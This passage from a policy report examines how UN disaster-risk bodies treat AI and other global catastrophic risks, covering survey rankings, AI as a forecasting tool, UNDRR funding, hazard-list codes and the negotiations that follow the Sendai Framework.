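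The report also covers disasters much smaller than one that kills a tenth of the world's population. A global risk need only have "a significant negative impact" on a large portion of humanity, and 84 per cent of the people surveyed for the report thought misinformation was already having one.

The survey was better designed in some respects than the one for the briefing note. Respondents rated the likelihood and severity of each risk separately on a scale from 1 to 7, so readers can tell a probable danger from a remote one. The UN also reported that it discarded 675 of the 1,786 responses, mostly because they were incomplete. Of the 1,111 that remained, 83 came from member states.

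| Risk | Rank by importance, out of 28 | Importance score | Preparedness of international institutions, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Natural hazards | 4 | 35.0 | 4.4 |
| Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

The ranks exaggerate the differences between risks. Fewer than two points separate the eleventh risk from the twentieth, so a modest change in who answered could have moved AI several places. AI was also the risk that respondents most often expected to do serious harm within one to seven years (42 per cent), just ahead of a new pandemic (41 per cent).

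More surprisingly, AI was among the top ten risks in eastern and south-eastern Asia and in northern Africa and western Asia, but not in Europe and North America, where most research on existential risk takes place. The finding is tentative, because only 90 people answered from the first region and 71 from the second. Still, it counts against the view that worry about AI is a Western preoccupation that a small group brought into the UN, though respondents may have had more ordinary harms in mind than that group does.

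The United Nations used importance and preparedness to identify 11 "global vulnerabilities", which include AI, biorisks, new pandemics and natural hazards. Guterres then committed to setting up a team on misinformation, finishing procedures for responding to complex global shocks by December 2025, and publishing a second report by December 2026. The procedures grew out of the Emergency Platform he had proposed in 2021. None of the commitments is specifically about AI or engineered pathogens, and none assigns a task to UNDRR. If the UN wants a permanent place to track such risks, the Secretary-General's office now has a stronger claim to the work than UNDRR.

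### AI as a tool

Since 2023, people working on disasters have treated AI much more often as a tool than as a hazard. The co-chairs of the 2025 Global Platform did so, as did the people who revised the hazard list. The revised list does not include AI systems, but a separate group in the project worked to make the hazard profiles easier for software to read. UNDRR and the International Science Council referred to advances in machine learning when they explained this aim.

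*Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), a draft plan from the research programme IRDR, recommends AI for predictive modelling and real-time risk analysis. IRDR works closely with UNDRR but does not speak for it.

Forecasters and emergency managers have practical uses for AI, and it has become much better and cheaper. That is enough to explain this interest in using AI without the 2023 publications, which were about its dangers. A flood agency can now test an AI forecast against last year's river levels, but it can do little by itself about how an AI company behaves.

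Both views of AI apply to early warning. Stauffer and colleagues' warning about officials who rely on AI to spot a pandemic also applies to floods. Suppose a disaster agency adopts a forecasting system that learns from 40 years of rainfall and performs better than the old method in 19 years out of 20. In the twentieth year, a storm comes that is unlike anything in its records, and the system predicts an ordinary day. If the agency has dismissed its human forecasters by then, the worst disaster will be deadlier even though the average forecast has improved. UNDRR could write guidance on this without settling any argument about extinction, and disaster agencies are already its audience.

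### Assessments, strategy and money

The 2022 edition of the Global Assessment Report, UNDRR's main publication, had background papers on existential risk and global catastrophe. The 2025 edition's headline result was the full annual cost of disasters. That is a good way to persuade finance ministers to pay for prevention, but it draws attention to disasters frequent enough to have a yearly cost.

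UNDRR's strategic framework for 2026 to 2030 allows more work on AI but doesn't require any. Its core functions are activities, such as convening, that could apply to an engineered virus as easily as to an earthquake. Funding limits the agency more than the framework does, because donors earmark most of the money it receives.

The two projects on hazards had different sources of funding, which may explain a good deal of the change. The Simon Institute paid for the survey and the literature review behind the 2023 briefing note. In the 2025 revision of the hazard list, UNDRR thanked the governments that give it core funding, led by Sweden, Norway, Japan, Switzerland and Finland, and the International Science Council thanked the Academy of Sciences in Taipei. UNDRR's member states and partners use the list every day, so UNDRR can pay for it from general funds. The work on existential risk had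 depended on an outside organisation with a particular interest in the subject, and a sequel would probably need another.

### Towards an agreement after 2030

IRDR wants to inform the negotiations on a successor to the Sendai Framework, expected from 2027, by assessing what has and has not worked. Its research priorities include "emerging risks, and extreme hazards", a phrase broad enough to cover engineered pandemics and AI. Most of the others are more familiar, such as better data on losses, local early warning, finance and the needs of marginalised people.

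The record so far will probably push the negotiations in the same direction. IRDR reports the clearest progress on three of the framework's seven targets, those on deaths, national strategies and early warning. It reports limited or no progress on the other four, which concern the number of people affected, economic losses, damage to infrastructure and international cooperation. Governments that have missed more than half of their existing targets have good reason to concentrate on those, and the G77 had already objected to new issues in 2023.

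People who want the next agreement to cover AI would find it easier to start with the hazard list, which governments do not negotiate line by line. Each code in the list's new numbering system has two letters for the type of hazard, two digits for the group and two for the hazard itself. Cyber hazards run from TL0101 to TL0107, so a profile on AI failures could be added as TL0108 without changing any existing code.

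The timing would also suit them, because the next update should come at about the time the negotiations begin. Jacot Des Combes (2025), who managed the 2025 revision, told IRDR's scientific committee in October 2025 that the next one would follow "in a couple of years" (*The 2025 Hazard Information Profiles Update*). One of the revision's recommendations is that future reviews look harder for emerging hazards in some categories, but the partners have not said which ones.
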